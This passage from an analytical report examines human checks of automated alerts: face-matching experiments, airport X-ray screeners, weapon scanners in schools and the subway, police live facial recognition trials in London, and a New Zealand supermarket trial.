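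**Judging first**, before seeing the computer's answer, did not fully protect people from its mistakes in the experiment by Hua and colleagues. In 138 of 774 judgements (18%) on pairs the computer got wrong, people dropped a correct answer for the computer's wrong one. The experiment had no group that saw the computer's answer straight away, so it can't show whether judging first prevented any mistakes. Kokje's team cites early studies from other fields in which judging first reduced over-reliance, and early work on faces in which it changed people's reliance and confidence but not their overall accuracy. Nobody has published a figure for false matches in particular.

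**Training** has even less evidence behind it. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock describe face-matching ability as rather resistant to training, while Naser and colleagues cite evidence that specific training and feedback on mistakes can improve even non-experts. Both may be true if most courses are poor and a few are good. Neither group tested a course or gives a figure for how training changes people's tendency to accept a computer's false match.

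There is better evidence for choosing able staff. Mueller's participants who were better at the task alone also made better use of the system's help. But ability did not protect people from a colleague's mistake. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, viewers knew the decision of another viewer who supposedly had exceptional face recognition skills. Their own decisions shifted towards it, and the skilled viewers shifted as much as everyone else. A skilled guard would presumably make fewer mistakes to begin with, but would still need to decide before hearing a colleague's opinion.

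Shops would have to test guards to find the able ones. The whole session in Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's study, with 80 pairs of faces and several questionnaires, took 16 minutes on average, so a similar test could fit into a job interview.

**Combining independent judgements** with a formula improves average accuracy, Phillips and colleagues found. Barragan's team doubts that this helps with false matches, since lookalikes tend to fool both people and software. They suspect that the gain came mostly from people recognising true matches the software had missed, for instance because of poor image quality. The studies that combined judgements did not separate false matches from missed ones, so they give no figure that would test this.

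### What fits into a minute

All of these experiments took place on a screen, with no real person to turn away. Guards could still easily copy some of what they tested. A guard could look at the faces for ten seconds before reading anything else on the phone, and could treat a covered face as a reason for extra doubt.

A shop could also tell guards to press "no match" whenever they would only be guessing. In Hua's experiment, before participants saw the computer's answer, those who said they were guessing were right 57% of the time, little better than chance, while those who felt definite were right 74% of the time. The rule works less well once people have seen the computer's answer, because it makes them feel surer. Definite answers then rose from 34% to 44% of the total. Guards would therefore need to decide how sure they are before they see the percentage, but most phones show it from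 the start.

A second person could help if one is nearby. The first guard would have to hand over the phone without giving an opinion, which takes a few seconds and some self-restraint.

The supplier would have to make the other changes. The phone could show only the two faces, ask whether they match, and reveal the score and the offence after the guard answers. Guards need any warning about violence before they approach someone, but it could appear as soon as they confirm the match, since a "no match" ends the matter. The guard's judgement still wouldn't be independent, because the alert itself suggests a match. But the guard would compare Helen's face with the woman's before seeing the woman's record of threatening a cashier.

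## Studies of security screeners who handle threat alarms

A guard who gets a face alert can only compare pictures with the person, while staff who get an alarm about a bomb or a knife can usually open the bag. If people handle face alerts badly mainly because they can't check whether the alert is correct, staff who can look inside the bag should do much better.

### A red frame on an X-ray

At airport checkpoints, software searches X-ray images of hand luggage for possible explosives and draws a red frame around anything suspicious. In most countries, a framed bag goes automatically to a second officer, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. In some countries, the screener at the monitor judges the framed area first and can override the alarm by clearing the bag if it looks harmless. Psychologist Adrian Schwaninger's research group in Switzerland has measured how screeners use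 this override.

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a test of 122 airport screeners on simulated X-ray images with three versions of the software. The group's research centre, CASRA, published the detailed figures in *Science & Security* (2021).

| Software | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were right | Alarms screeners accepted |
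|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to machines then in use | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Tuned for fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The last two columns almost agree, but this doesn't show that screeners judged the alarms correctly. A perfect screener would produce the same agreement by accepting every true alarm and no false ones, yet screeners using the first version cleared about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which lack the wires and battery of a finished bomb and look like a harmless lump. Similarly, if half of a shop's alerts are wrong and guards reject half of all alerts, the ones they reject may be correct.

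The screeners still accepted true alarms more often than false ones and cleared most of the false ones, which spared many passengers a search. They found 79% to 88% of complete bombs, even with the version that flagged only 21% of explosives.

Trained staff easily recognise complete bombs, so Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) made the task harder by hiding them inside laptops and other electronic devices. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, they tested 100 professional screeners, who had up to 15 seconds per image. The software flagged 75% of the bombs and 9% of harmless images. Some screeners saw the devices in separate trays, and others saw them packed inside bags.

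| What screeners did | Device in a tray | Device inside a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared a true alarm | 42% | 54% |
| Accepted a false alarm | 13% | 8% |
| Missed a bomb the software had not flagged | 60% | 82% |

Screeners with the software found more bombs in trays than colleagues without it. But they found about half of the bombs in trays and two fifths of those in bags, fewer than the software had flagged by itself. People in the face-matching experiments also did worse than an accurate system alone. The figures in the last row are rough, since each screener saw only four unflagged bombs, and some of those may have been hard to see.

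The screeners' mistakes ran in a different direction from those in the face studies. On these averages, the screeners' sensitivity to whether an alarm was true was about 1.3, almost the same as that of the swayed guard in the invented shop, but they leaned towards no while the guard leaned towards yes. Only 12 of the 46 alarms each screener saw were right, and the researchers interpreted the result as a cry-wolf effect.

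The group's later experiment had more encouraging results. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 screeners on complete bombs, guns and knives, with software that was right in 48 of its 80 alarms. Screeners found at least 90% of the bombs and told correct alarms from incorrect ones well. The results probably differed because of what screeners could see. When a bomb's wires are visible, the screener can check the frame against them, whereas a false face match gives staff much less to check.

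This experiment also tested misplaced frames, where the software marked something harmless while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the same bag. The share of knives that screeners missed then rose by about eight percentage points. In a shop, an alert about Helen could likewise draw the guard's attention away from a man at the next till.

All of these tests took place on simulators, which showed screeners far more threats than real checkpoints do. CASRA estimates that only one or two in every hundred images at real checkpoints contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated ones that airports use as tests. At that rate, if software flagged 86% of explosives and 20% of harmless bags, roughly 6% of its alarms would be correct. The experiments may therefore understate how readily staff dismiss alarms at work.

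### Taking the override away

If fewer than half of the alarms are right, CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every flagged bag for a search, or having the system send it automatically. An earlier study, *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018), compared automatic referral with letting screeners clear alarms on screen, using screeners at two international airports. Automatic referral detected more explosives, with slightly more false alarms. Screeners with less than a year's experience gained most from the software.

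This is practical only if the software flags few bags. Some countries allow overrides because searching 20% of bags would clog a checkpoint. Simulations that CASRA cites suggest that checkpoints could search 5% without extra staff, and newer computed tomography scanners may have a false alarm rate below that.

A shop can't use the same remedy, although its alerts are often wrong too. Airports can drop the check at the monitor because a better one follows, and it delays an innocent passenger by a few minutes. In a shop, dropping the check would mean approaching everyone the software flags. The closest equivalent to opening the bag would be asking Helen for identification, which works only if the watchlist has a reliable name and she is carrying a document. She would also have to prove who she is in front of other customers to buy milk.

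### Scanners at the door

Weapon scanners in schools, stadiums and stations signal when they detect something shaped or composed like a weapon as people walk between two posts. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 of the state's school districts and found that every alert needs a human to verify it. Staff take the student aside, search their bag by hand and scan them with a metal-detecting wand. Each lane needs at least two people, whose training lasts between an hour and a day.

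New York police published results from a trial of Evolv weapons scanners in the subway. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days produced 118 false positives (4.29%) and found 12 knives and no guns. Police declined to say whether the knives were illegal. Even if all 12 were, only about 9% of the alarms were correct. At the same false positive rate, an entrance with 10,000 passengers a day would produce about 430 needless searches.

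The Legal Aid Society, quoted by City & State (2024), called the scanner trial a "failed pilot". Finding no guns is weak evidence of failure, since perhaps nobody scanned was carrying one, and the scanners may have deterred people who otherwise would have. But the police's four-sentence statement left out how long each screening took, how many officers it needed and how many riders refused, so outsiders can't tell how much of riders' and officers' time the 118 false alarms took up.

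The scanner's sensitivity setting works like a match threshold. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceiving customers by advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the complaint, the scanners had flagged laptops, binders and water bottles and missed a seven-inch knife that someone used to stab a student in October 2022. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that when officials at the student's school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting for all users in 2023 and warned that it would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff.

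A court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. In the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations. Evolv may not make claims about detection, false alarms or staffing without reliable evidence, and it had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The order covers what Evolv tells buyers, while schools still decide how staff should handle alarms. The EU's AI Act would add little, since scanners that only recognise objects mostly fall outside its high-risk rules.

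Staffing the scanners costs more than leasing them. KSL reports that one Utah school district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 each year for the staff who run the scanners. The district calls the scanners an effective deterrent and says fewer weapons now reach its schools.

### What opening the bag settles

A search usually settles a scanner alarm in a minute or so. Staff find a knife, or they find a laptop and the student goes to class. Either way, they don't have to choose between the student's account and the scanner's result. Over a term, staff also learn which objects set off the scanner and roughly how often it is right, whereas a guard who turns Helen away gets no such feedback.

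Screeners learn whether an alarm was correct only if they search the bag. If they clear a true alarm, the bag goes onto the aircraft unopened and nobody finds out. To measure these misses, airports project stored images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags and send testers through with dummy devices. Because the airports know where each planted threat is, they can count the ones that screeners miss.

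Shops could use the same method. A supplier could occasionally send a guard a test alert that pairs a listed person with a volunteer who looks similar, then withdraw it before the guard approached anyone. The share of these alerts that guards accepted would directly measure how often they miss false matches. This method would not identify people who were wrongly listed, and guards might behave differently if they could recognise the tests.

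Staff who can search students may not do so carefully. The Maryland study warns that schools often use teachers and administrators to run the lanes, which can mean less vigilance and more mistakes, and that some staff may be reluctant to search students at all. Searches are also intrusive, and a student stopped every morning for the same laptop may reasonably resent them. Still, a student stopped by a false alarm normally gets into the building, whereas Helen can end up outside the shop if a guard accepts a false match.

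### The alert that three people cancelled

Some weapon alarms come from cameras, and then staff have only a picture to check until someone reaches the person. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software called Omnilert that looks for visible guns in footage from their security cameras. On 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, a student sitting outside Kenwood High School with a bag of crisps. The official sequence appears in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a local councilman:

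- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** The school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a school safety official with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

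Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the crisp packet. He told a local television station, in an account carried by ABC 17 News, that he had wondered whether he was about to die.

The human check of the image worked very well. Three trained people rejected it within about two minutes. But the principal, who had received the alert only "for awareness", did not know they had rejected it and could contact the police without going through them.

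The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came as another text, which someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook. The principal noticed it only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds.

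Three people had rejected the camera alert, but the officers received it as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which gave them a strong reason to arrive with their guns drawn. Searching Allen showed whether he had a weapon, as it would have at a school entrance, but only after police had aimed guns at him.

Thousands of alerts had gone out since the school system bought the software in 2023, and fewer than 1% needed police. Cancelling alerts may work most of the time, but the published figures don't show whether other cancelled alerts led to confrontations. Although real threats were rare, the principal did not become dismissive of alerts as the airport screeners had. Calling was an understandable choice for someone who thought the alert was still open, because ignoring a real gun would be much worse than making a needless call.

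The school system retrained its administrators and promised reminders that most recipients get alerts only for information. The inspector general found no attendance logs to confirm that staff had received the original training. The report also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages. Changing the messages seems more reliable than training, because a frightened principal may not remember a training session. If a cancellation replaced the alert on every phone, anyone who opened it after 7:06 would see the cancellation before the picture.

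An override in a shop also has to reach everyone who received the alert. If one guard rejects Helen's match while the manager is already walking towards her with the alert on another phone, the rejection protects her only if it reaches the manager in time. Facewatch notifies police directly, so a guard who presses "no match" half a minute later would also have to stop the officer who is on the way.

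## Observers beside police facial recognition operators in London

In London, a researcher was in the room while police officers decided what to do about live alerts, whereas investigators had to reconstruct the Kenwood High School alert afterwards.

Between 2016 and 2019 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran ten tests of live facial recognition on real crowds, using watchlists of people it wanted to find. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial*, cover the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, observed all six from beginning to end. He concentrated on the control room, usually a van, where intelligence officers compared the camera image with the watchlist image for each alert. If they thought the two matched, they radioed a description to colleagues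 on the street. The researchers also talked to the officers who made the stops, and attended briefings and debriefings. Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, led the legal analysis. A UK research council paid for the work, and the force chose not to use its right of reply.

A shop guard does much the same task as the police operators, comparing two images of a stranger and then finding the right person among people who are moving. But police can check an identity on the spot, from a document or with a mobile fingerprint scanner, and in these tests they could arrest people who refused. A guard usually can't establish who someone is, but can still send them out of the shop. Because police checked identities, Fussey and Murray could find out which of the accepted matches were right, which shops can rarely do. The police also had several trained people on each alert, so one guard with a phone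 would probably not do better.

### What happened to 42 alerts

The software sent 46 alerts in the six tests. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street teams were ready and one repeat of an earlier match.

| Place (two days each) | Alerts | Rejected | Person lost in the crowd | Stopped, false match | Stopped, correct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
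| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts, or 38%, and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26. They lost four and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that the software had confused 14 of those 22 with somebody else, so eight of the 42 alerts, or 19%, were verifiably correct.

The real share of correct alerts could be higher, because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected or of the four who got away. If all 20 had been on the watchlist, two-thirds of the alerts would have been correct, but that is very unlikely because some of the rejected alerts paired images of people of different sexes or ethnicities.

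If all 16 rejected alerts were false matches, and the four people lost in the crowd are left out, the officers faced 30 false alerts and rejected just over half of them. This spared 16 people a police stop. Correct matches made up 21% of the alerts and 36% of the stops. But the officers also accepted 47% of the false alerts, about the same share as the swayed guard in the invented shop.

The operators seem to have got better at judging alerts. They accepted all five alerts in Stratford, all of which were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third test, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman. On the second day in Soho they rejected six of nine alerts and stopped one person, who had been correctly matched.

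Even that stop nearly did not happen. The officers still in the van were concluding that the match was probably false, because of an age difference, while a colleague who had already left was stopping the wanted person. In Romford, officers in the van rejected another alert that turned out to be correct. Nobody knows how many other wanted people officers let pass after rejecting an alert.

A stricter match threshold would have prevented most of the bad stops without any human judgement. The threshold was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Fussey and Murray list the score of every alert in Soho and Romford. All nine confirmed false matches scored 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct ones scored 0.61 or more. At a threshold of 0.61, police would have received seven alerts in those two places instead of 37. Six would have been correct, and officers rejected the seventh. Police would have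 made two fewer arrests. The sample is too small to choose a threshold from, but the software's scores separated correct matches from false ones better than the officers did.

A correct match didn't always mean the person was still wanted. In Romford, police stopped someone whose case the courts had already dealt with, because the watchlist was out of date. Operators could not have discovered this by comparing the faces, just as shop staff can't tell by comparing faces that someone was wrongly put on a watchlist.

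### The presumption to intervene

Officers heard at every briefing that an alert alone was not enough to identify someone. But Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat a stop as the normal response to an alert, often before anyone had finished checking it.

The briefings may have encouraged this. One officer told the Stratford team that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Boredom may have contributed too. In one ten-hour test the system sent a single alert, and officers acted on it and stopped the wrong person. But most of what the observers describe comes from how the force organised the work.

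Officers in Stratford stood so close to the cameras that a flagged person reached them within seconds, leaving control room staff almost no time to think. Standing further back would have given staff more time, but officers would have lost more people in the crowd. Equipment failures added to the time pressure. In Soho, an officer whose radio and tablet had both failed left the van to chase a flagged passer-by on foot. The match was false, and a later, unhurried review found important differences between the images.

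Sometimes the control room radioed a description while it was still discussing a match, so that colleagues could start looking. Every time it did this, officers tried to stop the person, even when the control room ended up rejecting the match. In the last test, the officers in the van settled on a rule of intervening when opinion was split.

The street teams in Romford also carried phone-sized devices that received each alert at the same moment as the van. The force intended these partly as a second check, but officers on the street never turned down a stop the control room wanted, and they often stopped people whom the control room had rejected or was still discussing. The devices also showed them candidates who scored below the match threshold. On the last day, street officers made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times. Two of those stops led to arrests and three were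 false matches.

One of the three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists to a side street. A researcher who saw this from nearby describes him as visibly distressed. The control room rejected the match only after the officers had stopped him.

A second checker can reduce or increase the number of innocent people approached, depending on whether either checker can act alone. In the invented shop, two independent guards approach 0.4 innocent people a day if both must accept an alert, but 3.6 if either can act alone, nearly twice as many as a single guard would. The AI Act's two-person rule, from which police may be exempt, requires both people to agree. The Romford devices let one person act on an alert alone.

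### What an observer sees and misses

In London, colleagues sometimes left the room while the operator was still deciding, or confronted someone after the operator had judged that the faces were different. These were two of the main ways the check failed, and the face-matching experiments couldn't reproduce them because they tested one person with two photographs and treated that person's answer as final. A shop with a guard on the phone and a manager on the floor could easily have the same problem.

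Fussey could not see what the officers would have done without an alert, so his observations can't separate automation bias from ordinary caution. An officer may doubt a match and still think a short conversation worthwhile if the listed person is wanted for violence. Officers stopped people to check a match, whereas a guard who asks Helen to leave has already decided, so the 14 wrong stops aren't equivalent to 14 wrong ejections.

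The cameras, watchlists and crowds also changed between tests, so practice may not explain why officers rejected more alerts later. The sample was small, with 42 alerts over six days, and the officers knew that a researcher was watching.

In 2025 the legal scholar Karen Yeung and her co-author Li re-examined police trials held from 2016 to 2020 in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice. *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West' with inadequate safeguards*, the University of Birmingham's summary of their work, also reports a presumption to intervene, but Yeung and Li took it from earlier evaluations, so it isn't a second, independent observation. Their own contribution is mostly legal. In the UK, police need reasonable suspicion to detain someone, and an alert alone does not provide it. If police lack it, people don't have to answer their questions. A stop made to settle a doubtful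 match quickly therefore relies on the person's cooperation, and many people probably don't know they can refuse.

### Mistaken for his brother

Shaun Thompson did refuse one request. He volunteers with a group that tries to keep young Londoners away from violence. On 23 February 2024 he walked past police cameras near London Bridge, and the software matched him to his brother. A court had issued a warrant for his brother for breaching bail after an allegation that he had caused Thompson serious harm.

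Thompson later brought a High Court case, and Holgate and Farbey (2026) record in their judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, that officers doubted whether he was the man on the list. They questioned him anyway, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. They let him go after looking up his brother's police record, and a passport photograph on his phone confirmed who he was. Thompson complains in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment on the Met police's use of live facial* that his bank cards and passport weren't enough to convince them.

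A brother must be one of the hardest false matches to spot, and the officers still noticed that something was wrong, so the human check more or less worked as a comparison of faces. But their doubt did Thompson little good, because it only led them to ask him for more proof.

### Fewer false alerts, but most still lead to a stop

False alerts are now much rarer. According to evidence in the judgment, the Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 from 2020 and raised it to 0.64 in July 2024. Between January and early September 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false, or one false alert for every 33,435 faces. None of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year was false, and 12 were false between January and 10 October 2025. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, its commissioner also gives 12 for the whole of 2025, out of more than three million faces. He says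 that none led to an arrest and that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts.

Someone walking through London today is therefore very unlikely to set off a false alert. Most of this improvement must have happened before any officer looked at a screen, because an officer's check can't reduce the number of false alerts the software sends. Better software, the higher threshold and better watchlist photographs are all possible causes.

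The check looks no better than it did in 2019. Police had no contact with four of the 12 people in the judgment's 2025 figures, so they approached the other eight, or two-thirds. It is unclear whether officers rejected those four alerts or lost sight of the people. The comparable figure in Fussey's six tests was 47%, if all the rejected alerts were false. With only 12 cases the difference could easily be chance, but it fits the finding by Edakoth and colleagues that people struggle most with the false matches that get past a strict threshold.

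BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the force's figures for the year to September 2025. In that year, 962 arrests followed deployments, and the system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of whom were Black. The force says independent tests found the system balanced by ethnicity at its thresholds, and ten cases are too few to show whether it is. Any imbalance in the alerts would carry over to the stops, much as the model's bias carried over to people's choices in the hiring and lending experiment.

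### What the High Court decided

Thompson brought his case in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The force then reviewed its policy and published a new one that September. It settled the claims about the old policy and paid Thompson, so no court ruled on his stop.

In their remaining claim, Thompson and Carlo accepted that police may use live facial recognition, but argued that the new policy left officers too much freedom to choose where to use it and whom to look for. The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The policy allows the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in certain security operations, and where specific intelligence suggests that a particular person will be nearby. A senior officer must also find each use proportionate. The judges held that these limits were clear enough to satisfy human rights law.

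The judges did not decide whether the human check works. Their judgment quotes the policy's rules, which require officers to assess each alert and never to stop someone automatically. An alert is also not enough by itself for an arrest, a search or detention. But the policy includes a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, subject to that assessment. This may mean only that officers should act on matches they believe, or it could put the presumption to intervene into writing. The judges had no reason to choose between these readings, because the claim was about the clarity of the policy, not how officers apply it. They also did not consider whether the force's use of the cameras is proportionate, and they found the argument about racial discrimination too thin to affect the result.

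The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal* describes the ruling as allowing nationwide deployment, but the judges examined only the London force's policy. William Page, a legal academic writing for the law blog Inforrm, concludes that the policy's legality still rests on an incomplete analysis.

Thompson announced on the day of the judgment that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. By early December 2026 there was no news of permission to appeal or of a hearing. The force is expanding its use of the cameras, according to AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

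## The New Zealand supermarket trial with a two-person check

From 8 February to 7 September 2024, the supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island ran live facial recognition in 25 of its New World and PAK'nSAVE stores. Two trained members of staff had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require a similar check. In Romford, by contrast, police could stop a passer-by if either the control room or an officer on the street believed the alert.

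The New Zealand trial is the best-documented trial of facial recognition in shops. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, had recommended that Foodstuffs run a trial, and his office commented on the safeguards while the company designed them. He opened an inquiry in April 2024, and his staff visited 10 stores. Foodstuffs paid an analytics firm, Scarlatti, to evaluate the results.

### One alert every three days

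The cameras made 225,972,004 face scans, counting many shoppers more than once, and the software sent 1,742 alerts, or about 70 per store over seven months. At one alert every three days, the checkers can't have been worn down by too many alarms, as the airport screeners may have been, but they also got very little practice.

Each alert went to a handheld device about the size of a smartphone, on which staff could write notes. According to interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets*, the device showed extreme close-ups of faces, without hair or clothing. The Commissioner thought this made it harder to find and identify the right person. A close-up may be enough for comparing two pictures, but a manager looking for someone in a busy aisle also needs details such as clothing. The Commissioner recommended larger images, and devices that notify staff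 immediately when someone skips a step or misidentifies a customer.

The watchlist rules, including a separate list for each store, were close to those Foodstuffs uses now. Stores could not list children, elderly people or people with known mental health conditions, according to the law firm Buddle Findlay's summary, *Privacy Commissioner Finds Foodstuffs' Use Of Facial Recognition Technology Justified*. The campaigner Sagen quotes the inquiry report's finding that Foodstuffs should have checked for poor-quality stored images before the trial began.

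### The 534 alerts that staff did not confirm

Staff confirmed 1,208 of the 1,742 alerts. The other 534, or 31%, are the main evidence that shop staff do reject alerts. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner published both totals in its statement on the inquiry without explaining the difference, and staff may not have rejected all 534.

Some of the unconfirmed alerts probably result from poor record-keeping. The inquiry report, as Sagen quotes it, lists 104 cases with unclear notes. In 73 of these, the notes did not make clear whether the person was a match or whether staff had approached them. In the other 31, staff had approached the person but had not recorded a match. If all 104 are among the unconfirmed alerts, staff rejected at most about 430 alerts, a quarter of the total.

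The company's early figures point to a similar number. In September 2024 Foodstuffs North Island reported that staff had asked the person to leave in just under half of cases, only watched them in about a quarter, and done nothing in another quarter. The last group would include rejected matches, but it could also include alerts that staff did not respond to and listed people whom they recognised and chose to leave alone. In notes to the same announcement, the company described every alert as an offender the system had successfully identified, which does not allow for false matches.

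Those shares also suggest that staff sometimes acted without a confirmed match. Staff asked people to leave or watched them in nearly three quarters of the alerts, or close to 1,300, which is more than the 1,208 they confirmed. The company gave only rough fractions, so rounding could explain much of the gap, but the 31 approaches with no recorded match suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

If all 430 were false matches that staff caught, and the nine wrong approaches Scarlatti later counted were the only ones they missed, then staff caught 98% of false matches. Both assumptions are generous to the staff. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted about a fifth of the hardest false matches. Two checkers with that error rate would together catch 96%, but only if their mistakes were independent, which is unlikely.

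Shop staff had an advantage over the volunteers because they might know their own store's offenders by sight. But some false matches probably also went unnoticed, since a "confirmed" match meant only that staff had accepted it, whereas London police checked people's identity after stopping them. An innocent shopper whom an assistant watches for ten minutes may never find out why, and the store has no reason to correct its records.

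### From one mistake to thirteen

Published counts of the trial's mistakes range from one to thirteen, mostly because they count different things.

In its September 2024 figures, Foodstuffs acknowledged one misidentification and listed separately four cases in which staff had established who a customer was after speaking to them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* counts those four as mistaken identities too, for a total of five, or one in every 175 approaches. In December, Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) reported Scarlatti's final results. By then, staff had wrongly approached nine people and asked two of them to leave.

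| Count | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foodstuffs, September 2024 | The misidentification already in the news |
| 2 | Scarlatti's final report | Wrong people whom staff asked to leave |
| 5 | Consumer NZ | The company's one case plus its four others |
| 9 | Scarlatti's final report | Wrong people whom staff approached |
| Up to 13 | Inquiry report | Approaches without two people checking the match, or where staff found out afterwards that they had the wrong person |

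The highest figure may therefore include people who were correctly identified, since an employee who skips the second check may still approach the right person. The figure of nine, on the other hand, may be too low, because the Commissioner warned that limits in the data could hide more cases.

Sagen adds the 104 unclear cases to the 13 to get 117 potential failures of the check. The total is a useful measure of how much is unknown, but she later drops the word "potential", and a missing note doesn't show that staff misidentified someone. The 31 people whom staff approached with no recorded match are more worrying than the rest. Staff made about 870 approaches, so nine mistakes is an error rate of about 1%. If all 13 failures and all 31 of those cases involved the wrong person, the rate would be 5%. The true rate is probably nearer 1%, because wrongly accused people tend to object, though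 some will just leave.

Julian Benefield, the company's general counsel, said that with 1,742 alerts, Foodstuffs had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". That could be true of approaches, about 99% of which were correct (nine errors in 870), but not of alerts, because staff left nearly a third of those unconfirmed.

### Three forms of identification

*Supermarket facial recognition trial* (Conchie, 2024) describes the case that made the trial notorious. On the evening of 2 April 2024, Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, went to the New World Westend supermarket in Rotorua with her teenage son. A duty manager and a colleague came up to her in the meat section, and one of them told her loudly, "You have been trespassed and you need to go." In New Zealand, to trespass someone means to ban them formally from a property.

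Solomon told them she had never been trespassed and showed them three forms of identification, but they still insisted. She saw the picture they had been looking at on the phone, which seemed to be of a Māori woman in a cap, and told them it wasn't her. After about ten minutes she left without the chops and broke down in tears in the car park. She had not known the store was testing facial recognition.

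By then the staff had better evidence than a guard has when comparing two photographs. If the trespassed woman's name was on file, any one of the three documents could have settled whether Solomon was that woman. Solomon later told RNZ that the technology had been "worth more than my word and my ID and photo". Her account describes automation bias, but the staff also had other reasons to be on edge. The store had reported more than 100 incidents of retail crime that year, and a customer had allegedly put a duty manager in hospital not long before.

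Foodstuffs called the incident a "genuine case of human error" and apologised. According to Sagen, the inquiry report identified four factors behind "a serious misidentification incident", including low-quality images on the watchlist. She does not name the store, but it is probably this one.

Accounts differ on how many people checked the match. Foodstuffs described its usual rule of having two trained employees check a match and said that "our team didn't err on the side of caution". In Te Ao Māori News' *Māori leaders question Bunnings facial recognition rollout* (2026), Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori technology specialist who advises the hardware chain Bunnings, says that a photograph of Solomon also went to Australia, where the match was wrongly confirmed again. That would mean a third check also failed. Taiuru also told the NZ Herald that people who check matches by hand often still rely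 on the AI instead of their own common sense.

Benefield blamed "human error", not software, for all nine misidentifications. That would be fair if staff had approached the wrong customer after a correct alert, a mistake the close-up images made easier. But in a false match, the software makes the first mistake and staff fail to catch it, so "human error" describes only the second. The published counts don't separate the two cases. This resembles Ben Green's fear that human oversight of government algorithms shifts the blame for a flawed tool to front-line staff. Foodstuffs responded with more training, and Solomon pointed out that staff had already been trained before the trial.

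Solomon took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which hears discrimination and privacy claims. RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail* (2024) reports her argument that Foodstuffs ran a live trial of a technology with known bias, at settings that invited racial discrimination. By her account, the company replied that her claim was against the wrong party because the store's owner runs the store. That defence shows how hard it is to assign responsibility when a franchisor designs the check and a local owner's staff carry it out. In December 2024 Solomon described the process as slow, and there has been no news of a ruling since.

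### Why the threshold went up

Foodstuffs raised its match threshold from 90% to 92.5% after two misidentification incidents, according to Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future*, another law firm's reading of the report. Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* adds that the company also changed the images, the way staff checked alerts and the training, and that no further harmful incidents followed. Because the company made all four changes together, nobody can tell which one helped. Only the higher threshold protects customers even when staff are careless, because it stops some false alerts from reaching staff.

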